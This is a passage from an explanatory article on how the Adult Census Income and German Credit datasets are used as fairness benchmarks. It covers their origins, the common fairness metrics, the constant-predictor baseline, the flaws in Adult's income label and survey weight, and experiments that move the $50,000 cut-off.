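# The Adult Census Income and German Credit Datasets as Benchmarks: Their Limitations and the Effects of Data Preparation

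## What does a fairness test on a table of people measure?

Adult and German Credit are two public tables in which each row describes one person. One column, the label, holds a yes-or-no fact that a computer program, called a model, tries to predict from the other columns. Researchers in fair classification study whether such predictions treat groups of people differently, and they have tested their methods on these tables for more than fifteen years. They typically train a model, then measure how often its predictions are right and how much they differ between groups such as men and women. They then apply a method meant to narrow that difference and measure both things again.

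### The two tables

Adult has data on 48,842 people. Ding, Hardt and colleagues found in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that the rows come from the 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's download page, *Adult* (1996), lists 14 attributes: age, type of employer, education (once as a name and once as a number), marital status, occupation, place in the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, country of origin and a survey weight. The label records whether the person's income is above $50,000 a year, a high cut-off for 1994. About two thirds of the people are men. The dataset has a fixed split of 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows.

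German Credit is much smaller, with 1,000 loans and 20 attributes. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes the status of the borrower's checking account, the length, size and purpose of the loan, savings, employment, housing and age. The label is "good" or "bad" credit risk, and 700 of the borrowers are good. One column combines sex with marital status, and the published key to the table's codes contains errors. The dataset also comes with a cost table that treats accepting a bad borrower as five times as costly as refusing a good one.

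### The steps of an experiment

Researchers first choose a protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups whose treatment by the model they will compare. On Adult this is usually sex, race or age. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers typically reduce race to white and non-white, although the file has five categories. On German Credit the attribute is sex or age, with age usually split at 25.

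Before training a model on the downloaded file, researchers have to prepare the data. They decide which columns to keep, whether age stays a number or becomes an interval such as 25 to 60, and how to turn entries like "Private" and "State-gov" into numbers that the software accepts. About 3,620 of Adult's records have missing values. Le Quy and colleagues found that many researchers delete these records, while others keep the whole file or do not explain what they did.

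The researchers then split the rows into training rows, which the model learns from, and test rows, which they use only to score it. On a small table, researchers often use cross-validation, which means they cut the rows into, say, five parts and train five times, holding out a different part for testing each time.

The model is a classifier, a rule for assigning labels that a program learns from the training rows. Logistic regression multiplies the value in each column by a weight and adds up the results, while a decision tree sorts people by checking one attribute at a time. The researchers then compute the gaps between groups and the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of people whose label it predicts correctly. Finally, they apply a fairness intervention, a method meant to reduce one of those gaps, and compare the results before and after.

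Ding and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their own reconstruction of Adult. They trained gradient boosted decision trees, a model that combines many small trees, and applied three interventions to it. For each intervention, they plotted accuracy alongside two measures of the gap between groups.

### The measures and what they compare

A fairness test starts with four counts for each group. If the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000, true positives are people the model correctly classifies as earning more than $50,000, and false positives are people it wrongly classifies that way. True negatives are people the model correctly classifies as earning $50,000 or less, and false negatives are people it wrongly classifies that way. These counts determine two rates. The true positive rate is the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom the model classifies correctly, and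 the false positive rate is the share of people earning $50,000 or less whom it classifies as earning more.

The simplest measure ignores the truth altogether. The demographic parity difference compares the share of each group that receives the favourable prediction. In the following formulas Ŷ is the prediction, Y the true label and A the protected attribute, with 1 for the favourable outcome. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for an open-source package that computes such measures, gives the difference as

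$$\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) \; - \; \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

and the corresponding ratio as

$$\frac{\min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}$$

Equal treatment in this sense means a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. Some researchers subtract one named group's figure from the other's and keep the sign, so the result also shows which group fares worse.

The same formulas work on the data before anyone trains a model, with the true label Y in place of the prediction. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019), in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, counted the people in Adult's training file by sex and income:

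| | Above $50,000 | At or below | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,662 | 15,128 | 21,790 | 30.6% |
| Women | 1,179 | 9,592 | 10,771 | 10.9% |

The base rate is the share of a group with the favourable outcome in the data. Here the two base rates differ by 0.196, and their ratio is 0.358. Any model that predicts income reasonably well on this table will reproduce a good part of that gap, because the gap is in the labels.

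Papers often compare the ratio with a threshold of 80%, which comes from US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adult's labels fail this test by a wide margin. German Credit's labels pass it by age, at least in the 700 training rows that Valentim and colleagues used. In those rows, 62 of the 105 borrowers under 25 were good risks, compared with 428 of the 595 others, a ratio of 0.82. The labels would have failed if two of those 62 borrowers had been bad risks instead.

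The threshold probably doesn't belong in these papers. Fairlearn's developers argue in *Common fairness metrics* that the rule isn't valid outside US employment law, and that even there a violation only opens a case, since a court would still look for a causal link and consider the particulars. Neither table records hiring decisions. The rule's status within US employment law is now uncertain too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has moved to rescind the guidelines that contain it, and in October 2026 the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

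Two further measures bring the true label back in. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates between groups a and b:

$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b) \right|$$

It is large when the model overlooks high earners in one group more often than in the other. The equalized odds difference adds the false positives. With TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it is

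$$\max\left( |TPR_a - TPR_b|, \; |FPR_a - FPR_b| \right)$$

Fairlearn measures equalized odds by the larger of the two gaps, so its values run from 0 to 1. Le Quy and colleagues add the two gaps together, which gives a range of 0 to 2. A reader comparing "equalized odds" figures from two papers has to check which version each one used.

These measures can give opposite results for the same model. Adult's counts are enough to show this with three hypothetical predictors on the training file. The first copies every label correctly. The second does the same but also predicts that 2,114 of the women who earn $50,000 or less earn more than that, the number needed to raise the share of women predicted to earn above $50,000 to the men's share. The third predicts that everyone earns $50,000 or less.

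| Predictor | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100% | 0.196 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2,114 women | 93.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.220 |
| Places nobody above | 75.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect predictor fails demographic parity because the base rates differ. The second predictor fixes that with 2,114 errors, the fewest possible on these rows for any predictor with equal rates for the two sexes. But all of its errors fall on one sex, which the equalized odds difference reflects. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a worse version of this case in their textbook, which Fairlearn quotes. A company hires at the same rate from two groups, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. It satisfies demographic parity, yet the carelessly chosen group goes on to build up a worse record.

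Which gap matters depends on what one believes about the labels. According to Fairlearn, demographic parity makes sense if the data misrepresent the world or accurately record an unjust one. Equalized odds and equal opportunity rely on the label being a good measure of what the model should predict. The numbers in the table cannot show which of these assumptions holds. Someone who thinks women earned less in 1994 for unjust reasons would probably not call a model fair just because it predicts those earnings equally well for both sexes.

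### The constant predictor

The last row of that table is for a constant predictor, which gives everyone the most common label, "at or below $50,000" on Adult. No man or woman receives the favourable prediction, so every rate in the formulas is zero for both sexes, and so is every difference between them. (The demographic parity ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.) The predictor is still right about three quarters of the time, because 76.07% of the full dataset is at or below $50,000, according to Adult's documentation file, Kohavi and Becker's *uci census codebook*. On the training rows it is right for 89.1% of the women and 69.4% of the men, but this gap does not affect any of the three difference measures.

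Accuracy on Adult therefore has a floor of about 76%, and the ceiling is not far above it. Ding and colleagues report 85% for a standard logistic regression. In the 1990s Kohavi and Becker listed results for sixteen algorithms, with accuracies from 78.6% to just under 86% after deleting records with missing values. An intervention that makes favourable predictions rarer for everyone moves a model towards the constant predictor and shrinks the gap. Even if the model ends up making the same prediction for everyone, it loses about nine points of accuracy. A result such as "gap close to zero, accuracy 78%" is only about two points more accurate than a predictor that uses no information about individuals.

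On German Credit, the most accurate constant prediction is "good", which is right for 70% of borrowers. Under the dataset's own costs, however, refusing everyone is better than accepting everyone. Accepting all 1,000 applicants would mean 300 bad loans at five units each, or 1,500 units, while refusing them all would mean losing 700 good loans at one unit each, or 700 units.

### Where an intervention can act

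A fairness intervention can change the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) sorted 341 publications this way and counted 123 on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some publications in more than one category.

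Kamiran and Calders proposed several of the standard data interventions, which *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) reviews. Massaging changes the labels of selected people close to the model's dividing line between the two predictions. Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some rows count for more than others, with the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

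for each combination of group and label. On Adult's training file a woman above $50,000 gets a weight of 2.20 and a man above it 0.79, while the weights below the line are 0.85 for women and 1.09 for men. After weighting, both sexes have the same base rate of 24.1%, and a learning algorithm that respects the weights no longer finds a link between sex alone and income. Other columns may still carry one. An attraction of such methods is that they work with any kind of model. Critics call them intrusive because they alter the data.

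An intervention on the training adds a constraint or penalty to the algorithm's objective to trade some accuracy for a smaller gap. An intervention on the outputs adjusts the trained model's predictions without changing the model, for instance by lowering the score that members of one group need for the favourable prediction. Ding and colleagues used one intervention of each kind. Their data intervention, learning fair representations, rewrites each person's attributes to hide group membership while keeping as much other information as possible.

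Data preparation and data interventions both change the table before training, but for different purposes. People prepare data, for example by deleting incomplete records or putting ages into intervals, so that the software can use the file, and they would do the same if the rows described something other than people. They intervene on data, for example by reweighing the rows, to narrow the gap between groups.

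Routine data preparation and fairness interventions can use the same operations. Suppression, one of Kamiran and Calders's interventions, deletes the protected attribute and the columns most closely correlated with it. Valentim and colleagues treat deleting the protected attribute alone as a routine preparation step. Similarly, random undersampling is a common way to balance an uneven label by discarding rows from the larger class until the classes are equal in size. When it is applied to the four combinations of sex and income instead, it leaves 1,179 rows in each, so men and women in the training data have the same rate of high income.

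## Why do so many studies use the same two datasets?

Both datasets became public in the 1990s, when researchers wanted to find out which learning algorithms classify best and needed files that anyone could obtain. Neither was originally a test of fairness. Benchmarks, shared datasets on which researchers score competing methods, were still fairly new. Ding and colleagues date their use in machine learning to the late 1980s, and the UCI repository opened in 1987. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), government funders introduced benchmarks because they wanted a better measure of what their grants had achieved.

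### From classifier contests to public files

German Credit became known through StatLog, a European Community project that compared classification methods from statistics, machine learning and neural networks. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, who edited the project's 1994 book, report that participants ran about 400 experiments, testing about 20 methods on about 20 datasets. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg supplied the German Credit data. Some of the algorithms could not handle categorical variables, so Strathclyde University converted the data into 24 numeric columns, and StatLog gave that version to every algorithm for uniformity.

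StatLog scored each algorithm by its average cost per borrower, using the dataset's own cost table. Refusing every borrower costs 0.70 units per borrower, and only 10 of the 22 algorithms did better. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest statistical methods tested, came first at 0.535, followed by logistic regression at 0.538. Most of the algorithms that did worse than refusing everyone had ignored the costs. Michie and colleagues also warned that the exercise was "somewhat contrived", because in real work the person building a classifier would learn about the data from experts in the field, whereas StatLog supplied the data as tables and applied each method more or less automatically.

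The UCI Machine Learning Repository received German Credit on 16 November 1994 and still offers both the original file and Strathclyde's numeric version. The repository dates the donation of Adult to 30 April 1996, but the original notes, which the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* page reproduces, date it to 19 May.

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who donated the Adult dataset, worked on data mining at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Kohavi was about to publish a paper on NBTree, an algorithm that combines a decision tree with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each column as a separate piece of evidence. On Adult, NBTree had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 16.1% for naive Bayes alone and 15.5% for C4.5, a well-known decision tree program. The donors described the dataset as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records." In their notes, they listed sex and race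 among the columns without further comment.

### The move into fairness research

German Credit appeared in fairness research first, in a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues. Calders and colleagues used Adult a year later, partly because it records protected attributes, and Ding and colleagues know of no earlier fairness paper that used it. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues made Adult more popular with their paper on learning fair representations, a data intervention that hides group membership. Their method became a standard baseline, and researchers who wanted to compare a new method with the published results had a reason to use Adult too.

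Software then made it easier to keep using these datasets. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, the two best-known fairness toolkits, both include Adult among a few standard examples. German Credit comes with fairml, a package for the statistical language R, and RDocumentation's *german.credit* page gives the one-line command that loads the dataset.

By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness papers on Google Scholar that used Adult. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) made a more careful count in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. They searched the proceedings of seven major conferences and a set of specialised workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for articles whose titles contained strings such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "parit". Two of them read the results and removed papers that used these words in another sense, which left 558 articles. They recorded every dataset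 that an article used to train or test an algorithm, or examined in depth, and found 226.

Adult appeared in 118 of the articles. COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, appeared in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only six other datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and over 100 appeared in just one. The top three had 234 uses, more than all the single-use datasets combined.

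Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) surveyed a narrower field more recently in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*. They searched the Scopus database for computer science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and last updated the search in September 2025. From 1,722 results they selected 87 peer-reviewed studies of at least eight pages, then added eight more by following citations. The table gives the number and percentage of papers in each survey that use each dataset. Bank Marketing, the fourth dataset, records a Portuguese bank's sales calls.

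| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues (558 articles) | Nepomuceno and Petrillo (95 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |
| Bank Marketing | 19 (3%) | 27 (28%) |

The two surveys cover different kinds of research, so the higher percentages on the right don't show that use of these datasets grew between 2021 and 2025. The 558 articles include work on photographs and written text, where neither dataset would be useful, so 21% understates Adult's share of the research on tables. The 95 studies come from software engineering, where researchers often test programs for bias and a small table with a yes-or-no label is convenient. German Credit is a distant third in the broad survey and second in the software engineering survey. Both datasets were still standard in that field in 2025.

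### What the tables offer, and what reviewers expect

Researchers use these two datasets partly for practical reasons. Both are free, and their licence lets anyone share and adapt them if they credit the source. German Credit's original file is 78 kilobytes and Adult's training file is 3.8 megabytes, so a researcher can train hundreds of models on an ordinary laptop. Both have a label with two values, which the usual fairness measures require. Fabris and colleagues say the datasets' basic merit is that they come from human processes, include protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups. The difference in base rates is important to researchers testing an intervention, because they need a gap to narrow.

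Other datasets have these features too, so convenience can't explain why researchers settled on these two. Fabris and colleagues think the early papers made the two datasets famous, and that this fame gave researchers a reason to study new problems on them, which made them more famous still. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), who curate the UCI repository, write in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that researchers now choose datasets that already appear in the literature by default, and that many other good ones go undiscovered.

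Koch and colleagues measured this concentration across machine learning. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use and to tasks such as face recognition or machine translation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets and x_i is the number of times papers used dataset i, the version they applied, which corrects for small samples, is

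$$G_s = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2(n-1)\sum_{j} x_j}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when papers on a task use all its datasets equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. If a task has three datasets and papers use them seven times, twice and once, the coefficient is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the rise was weaker in research on language.

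They also found that in the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of usage. So a shortage of purpose-made data was usually not the reason for borrowing.

Koch and colleagues attribute this largely to incentives. Good results on an established benchmark help a paper get published, so researchers reuse benchmarks that others will recognise. Building a dataset is slow and earns less credit. Their figures cover tasks in general and don't isolate fairness research on tabular data, but Adult and German Credit fit the pattern well. Fairness researchers borrowed both datasets, which their donors had offered for comparing classifiers.

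Researchers may also use Adult because they cannot get access to some of the alternatives. Fabris and colleagues note that some of the datasets used only once are not public.

### The case for a shared benchmark

A field has good reasons to share a few datasets. If every paper used its own, a reader could hardly tell whether a smaller gap came from a better method or an easier dataset. Shared data also let a student who can't afford a survey test an idea. Koch and colleagues add that researchers need to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good. Much of what critics know about Adult's faults comes from its wide use.

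Fabris and colleagues make the more limited point that readers can take a recent paper's use of these datasets as a sign that its authors know the field's usual practice and did not make up data to fit their algorithm. An unfamiliar dataset gives no such assurance, because the authors might have tried ten others first.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) shows when comparison with earlier work is a good reason to reuse a dataset. It improves on a method that Kleinberg and colleagues had demonstrated on COMPAS. By then, Bao and colleagues had raised serious objections to COMPAS, including that its labels are biased and that nobody has a reliable record of the truth to correct them with. The paper accepts these objections and reports results on COMPAS only as a technical comparison with the earlier method. This seems reasonable, because the comparison is with a specific method and readers know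 not to conclude much else from it.

### Does the defence hold?

The argument from comparison only works if papers that name the same dataset used the same data, which is far from certain with these two. OpenML, another public repository, has a copy of Adult that is credited to Kohavi and Becker but, according to its description, is not the original, because some columns already contain intervals instead of numbers. The University of Toronto's benchmark task uses only the complete records from Adult. German Credit has had two official versions from the start. Longjohn and colleagues recount that Iris, another popular UCI dataset with only 150 flowers, circulated for years in several versions with different measurements, so the accuracies in many papers are not necessarily comparable.

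A careful author can avoid this problem by rerunning the older methods on the same prepared table as the new method. But the older methods will run on any suitable dataset, so that author no longer needs a famous one. Only authors who copy figures from earlier papers depend on everyone having used Adult, and they are also the ones whom differences between its versions can mislead. Known results still help an author check that a rerun of an old method works properly, but that hardly requires Adult to be the main test.

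Using a standard dataset also gives weaker assurance against hand-picked data than it seems to. Adult rules out invented data, but the author can still choose between sex, race and age, between several measures of the gap, and between the nine datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in ten or more articles. Selection can also happen without any single author controlling it. Longjohn and colleagues point out that a whole field can adapt to a benchmark over time, as new methods borrow tricks from earlier ones that did well on it. After fifteen years of work on Adult, some of the methods that survive are probably ones that happen to suit it.

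It is harder to tell whether authors use these datasets to satisfy reviewers or to compare results, because both motives lead to the same tables. But if a familiar dataset turns out to be faulty, an author who wants a meaningful comparison should correct the data or drop them, while one who wants to satisfy reviewers can carry on as before.

One such case is the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset, also from UCI. Its last column only marks which rows are for training and which are for testing. The documentation did not make this clear, and many highly cited papers trained models to predict that column as if it were the label. Their results were comparable with one another, but critics cited by Longjohn and colleagues say they were meaningless.

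In November 2019, the UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version of German Credit. Its *South German Credit* (2019) page explains that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The corrected version covers the same loans, so researchers would have lost little by taking the correction into account. Yet Fabris and colleagues list eight fairness papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as the protected attribute. Some of the five from 2020 were probably under way before the correction appeared, and their authors may not have heard of it. The three from 2021 are harder to excuse. The gaps these papers report between "men" and "women" can be compared with those in earlier papers, but none of them reliably measures a difference between the sexes.

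## What does Adult record, and what does its $50,000 cut-off do?

As far as Fabris and colleagues know, Adult has never had an official correction like the one for German Credit. It needed one, because its documentation is vague about where the data came from. The donors wrote that Barry Becker extracted the rows from "the 1994 Census database", but the United States holds its census only in years ending in zero.

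### From the survey to the file

Ding and colleagues traced Adult's rows to the March 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey. The Census Bureau runs this survey every month and adds questions about income and work in March. According to the 1994 file's entry at ICPSR, a social science archive, the income data refer to the preceding year, so Adult's label is about income in 1993.

The donors' own notes, the *uci census codebook*, contain clues to the source. They mention "the CPS files" when describing one column, and they give the conditions that Becker used to pick out "reasonably clean records":

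$$\text{AAGE} > 16, \quad \text{AGI} > 100, \quad \text{AFNLWGT} > 1, \quad \text{HRSWK} > 0$$

To be included in Adult, a person had to be at least 17, have an adjusted gross income above $100, have a survey weight above 1, and work at least one hour a week. The filter uses the Census Bureau's variable names. Two of them, AAGE for age and AGI for adjusted gross income, also appear in UCI's *Census-Income Database* (2000), the page for a related dataset that Kohavi and Terran Lane later drew from the 1994 and 1995 surveys.

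To rebuild Adult, Ding and colleagues matched every column except fnlwgt, the survey weight, to a variable in the underlying survey. Their table has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, and they describe it as a superset of the original. Its main advantage is that it gives incomes in dollars, while Adult records only whether a person's income is above $50,000. Researchers using the rebuilt table can therefore move the cut-off and see what changes.

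Becker's conditions exclude people with no working hours and people with almost no income, so Adult is a sample of workers, even though its name suggests adults in general. A model trained on it therefore has no data on people who lost a job and dropped out of work.

### Whose income does the label record?

Adult's label is based on adjusted gross income, a tax concept. The donors describe the task as predicting "whether a person makes over 50K a year", but they write in their notes that they made the label by cutting a variable called "agrossincome" at 50,000. UCI's page for the sister dataset confirms that this variable was adjusted gross income. The sister dataset uses total personal income instead, so UCI warns that the two labels may behave differently.

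IPUMS CPS, an archive that distributes the survey's files, defines adjusted gross income as taxable income before tax, minus items such as alimony and some retirement contributions. The Census Bureau estimated this figure instead of asking for it in interviews. Its tax model simulates people's tax returns and draws on outside sources, including statistics from the Internal Revenue Service. According to the IPUMS CPS entry for the original variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. Married couples in the US can file a joint return, so for many married people the "income" in Adult is probably the couple's income.

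*Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) raised this problem three years before Ding and colleagues rebuilt the table. It introduces HypDB, a program that checks whether other attributes explain a difference between groups in a database. In Adult, 11% of women and 30% of men have high incomes. After HypDB adjusted for other attributes, the figures were 23% and 25%. Marital status accounted for most of the change, followed by education. The data contain more married men than married women, and marriage is strongly associated with high income. The paper concludes that Adult is inconsistent and that nobody should use it to investigate gender discrimination.

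Adult's training file has 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives. Wives in 1994 were less likely than husbands to have paid work, but that difference was far too small to explain an eightfold gap. Becker's condition on adjusted gross income is a plausible cause. If the survey file recorded a couple's joint income only under the head of the filing unit, usually the husband, then the wife's entry would have been zero and the condition would have removed her.

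The difference of 0.196 between men's and women's base rates in Adult is a poor measure of unequal pay, because it partly reflects who is married and how the tax model assigns income. Husbands are 61% of the men, and many of them are probably credited with two people's earnings. Wives are 15% of the women, so most women have only their own income counted. Among married people the gap disappears, with 48% of wives and 45% of husbands in the training file above $50,000.

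HypDB's adjusted figures don't give the true pay gap either. According to the paper, Adult does not meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions. Adjusting for marital status is also awkward because the label may count one person's income for some people and two people's for others. Researchers can still use the table to check whether an intervention narrows a gap in predictions, but that gap has no clear meaning outside the table.

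### The survey weight

The column that Ding and colleagues couldn't match, fnlwgt, is short for "final weight". A survey never reaches every kind of person in the right proportion, so the Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight that says roughly how many people in the country they stand for. To estimate the share of people with high incomes, a statistician would calculate

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

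where w is a person's weight and y is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise. The base rates that papers quote for Adult are usually plain counts of rows, so they describe the sample and not the country.

The donors' notes explain how the Census Bureau arrived at the weights. It had independent estimates of the population in three forms: by state, by Hispanic origin with age and sex, and by race with age and sex. For each group g with an estimated population T, it scaled the weights of the group's members until they added up to T:

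$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \times \frac{T_g}{\sum_{j \in g} w_j}$$

Correcting the weights for one set of groups disturbs the totals for the others, so the Bureau went through all three sets six times. People with similar demographic characteristics should therefore have similar weights, but according to the notes this is true only within a state, because the survey combines 51 separate samples with different chances of selection. Adult has no column for the state, so a model trained on it has no information about which weights are comparable.

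The scale of the weight column is easy to misread. Fabris and colleagues give its mean as 189,664. If each weight were a number of people, Adult's 48,842 rows would stand for about 9.3 billion people, more than the world's population. The weights are probably in hundredths of a person, which gives a more believable 93 million. Fabris and colleagues say the column's precise definition is unknown. The survey has more than one weight, and the sister dataset uses a different one, the weight for the March supplement.

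Using fnlwgt to predict a person's income is a mistake, because it is a survey weight, not a characteristic of the person. The same person would have had a different weight if the Bureau had sampled their state more heavily, and someone applying for a loan has no survey weight. Because the Bureau adjusted the weights by race, sex, age and Hispanic origin, fnlwgt can also retain some information about protected attributes such as race and sex after a researcher deletes those columns. It probably retains little, and it is unlikely to change accuracy much, but there is no good reason to keep it as an attribute.

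UCI's page for the sister dataset says that its weight should not be used in classifiers, but the page for Adult lists that dataset's weight, fnlwgt, as a "Feature" with no description. Le Quy and colleagues discarded fnlwgt, while *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024), which tests language models on Adult, keeps it and removes only race.

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) drops fnlwgt, because it doesn't describe the individual, and the numeric copy of education. It then deletes duplicate rows, which leaves 26,904 of the roughly 32,560 rows in the training file. The donors counted only six duplicate or conflicting rows in all of Adult, so most of the deleted rows were probably different people who looked identical without fnlwgt.

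### Missing values, caps and old categories

About 7% of Adult's rows have at least one missing value. Fabris and colleagues count 2,809 missing occupations, 2,799 missing types of employer and 857 missing countries of origin, with no missing values in any other column. They suggest that the causes were recording mistakes and people who couldn't remember an answer. The Census Bureau had already filled in some other missing answers with estimates, which Adult doesn't mark.

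The column for capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as shares, stops at $99,999. Fabris and colleagues say the Census Bureau capped it to protect privacy, since a very large gain could identify someone. $99,999 is also the largest number that fits in the original variable, which has five digits according to IPUMS CPS's *UH_CPGAIN_A1*. The cap affects few people, because 44,807 of the 48,842 have no capital gains. It affects the label even less, because someone with a gain of $99,999 is almost certainly above the $50,000 cut-off.

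That near-certainty points to a more serious problem with the column. IPUMS CPS's *CAPGAIN* explains that capital gains, like adjusted gross income, come from the tax model and can belong to a jointly filing couple. Taxable gains are part of adjusted gross income, so a model that uses this column to predict the label is partly relying on a number used to calculate that label. This makes Adult easier than predicting income from someone's job and education.

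People also tend to under-report their income in household surveys, which Fabris and colleagues describe as a common concern at the Census Bureau. The tax model uses other sources too, but it presumably starts from what people told the interviewers, so under-reporting would carry over into the label. Some people with incomes just above $50,000 would then be labelled as below it. For fairness research, this matters most if some groups under-report more than others, because a model could then be wrong more often about one group only because that group's labels are less accurate.

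The race categories are out of date. One of the five combines Asian people with Pacific Islanders. Two others, American Indian and "Other", each make up less than 1% of the rows. Adult also has no column for Hispanic origin, so researchers can't use it to study Hispanic people as a group. The survey did record Hispanic origin, and the Census Bureau had added 2,500 housing units to the March sample to get more reliable information on Hispanic people.

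Adult's worst problems arose after the survey, when the donors chose which people to keep and what to predict. Few of its faults come from poor fieldwork. Interviewers trained by the Census Bureau reached over 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties, at home or by phone. A major redesign in January 1994 had just introduced a new questionnaire meant to improve the quality of the data. The documentation was good enough for Ding and colleagues to match 13 columns more than 25 years later, which would be impossible for many machine learning datasets.

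### Who needs this prediction?

Fabris and colleagues call Adult's prediction task contrived and say that its social utility "appears rather limited". No known institution makes decisions about people by predicting whether their income was above $50,000. German Credit, by contrast, comes from a bank that had to decide about loans.

By contrast, *Few-Shot Fairness* argues that income predictions are valuable in banking, insurance and policymaking, because income data help to assess creditworthiness, set premiums and design welfare programmes. But these are mostly uses for income data, and predictions are a poor substitute. A bank can ask an applicant for a payslip. A government setting a minimum wage needs population statistics, which the survey already provides without predicting anybody's income. A company might reasonably want to estimate incomes it can't ask about, but it would want the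 amount, and it would be unlikely to choose a cut-off from the 1990s.

Some researchers reinterpret the label to make the task more realistic. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method for checking software that screens job applicants. In its test on Adult, an income above $50,000 stands for the decision to advance an applicant, and education, weekly hours and type of employer stand for merit. The paper says the groups' base rates make "the real disparity visible before any model is trained".

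The disparity in the table is real, but it isn't about hiring, because everyone in Adult had work and no employer chose between them. The label may also depend on a spouse's earnings, which no recruiter should consider. The test can show that the method runs on this kind of table and finds disparities in it, but it provides very little evidence of how the method would perform on real job applications.

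### Accuracy by group

In Adult, an income of $50,000 is at the 76th percentile, so about 24% of people have the favourable label. Ding and colleagues found that the same income is at the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women, so only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women have that label.

The cut-off can make a model's accuracy look high for groups in which few people earn more than $50,000. The logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained was right for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, compared with 85% of people overall. But the constant predictor, which predicts a low income for everyone, would be right for 88% of Black people and 89% of women, because those are the shares with low incomes given in *FairTest* (2015), a paper on finding discrimination in data. The table compares the two predictors. The model's accuracy on men is an estimate from its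 accuracy on women and overall.

| Group | Constant predictor | Logistic regression | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 |
| Men | 70% | about 81% | about 12 |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 4 |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 3 |

Most of the model's high accuracy on women comes from their base rate. The model improves on the constant predictor by about 4 percentage points for women and about 12 for men. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the constant predictor makes fewer errors on women to begin with. But the model also removes a slightly smaller share of those errors for women, about 33% compared with 38% for men.

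Fabris and colleagues also point out that a constant predictor does very well on Black people, but the 93% accuracy they give can't be right for the group as a whole. It conflicts with FairTest's 88% and with the percentile that Ding and colleagues found, and it would make the logistic regression less accurate than the constant predictor.

True positive rates give a more useful comparison, because the constant predictor scores zero on them. Ding and colleagues report rates of 58.0% for White people and 46.5% for Black people. The model is thus more likely to place a high-income Black person below the cut-off than a high-income White person, even though it is more accurate on Black people overall. A researcher who compared only accuracy between groups on Adult would conclude that the model favours Black people.

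### Moving the cut-off

Kohavi and Becker do not explain in their notes why they chose $50,000. Ding and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by varying the cut-off from about $6,000 to about $70,000 on their rebuilt table. At each cut-off, they relabelled everyone and trained gradient boosted decision trees to predict the new labels. They did this with no fairness intervention and then with each of three interventions. One learns fair representations of the data, one by Agarwal and colleagues trains the model repeatedly with changing penalties for errors, and one by Hardt and colleagues adjusts the finished model's predictions for each group. The people and their attributes stayed the same, so differences in the results have to come from the cut-off.

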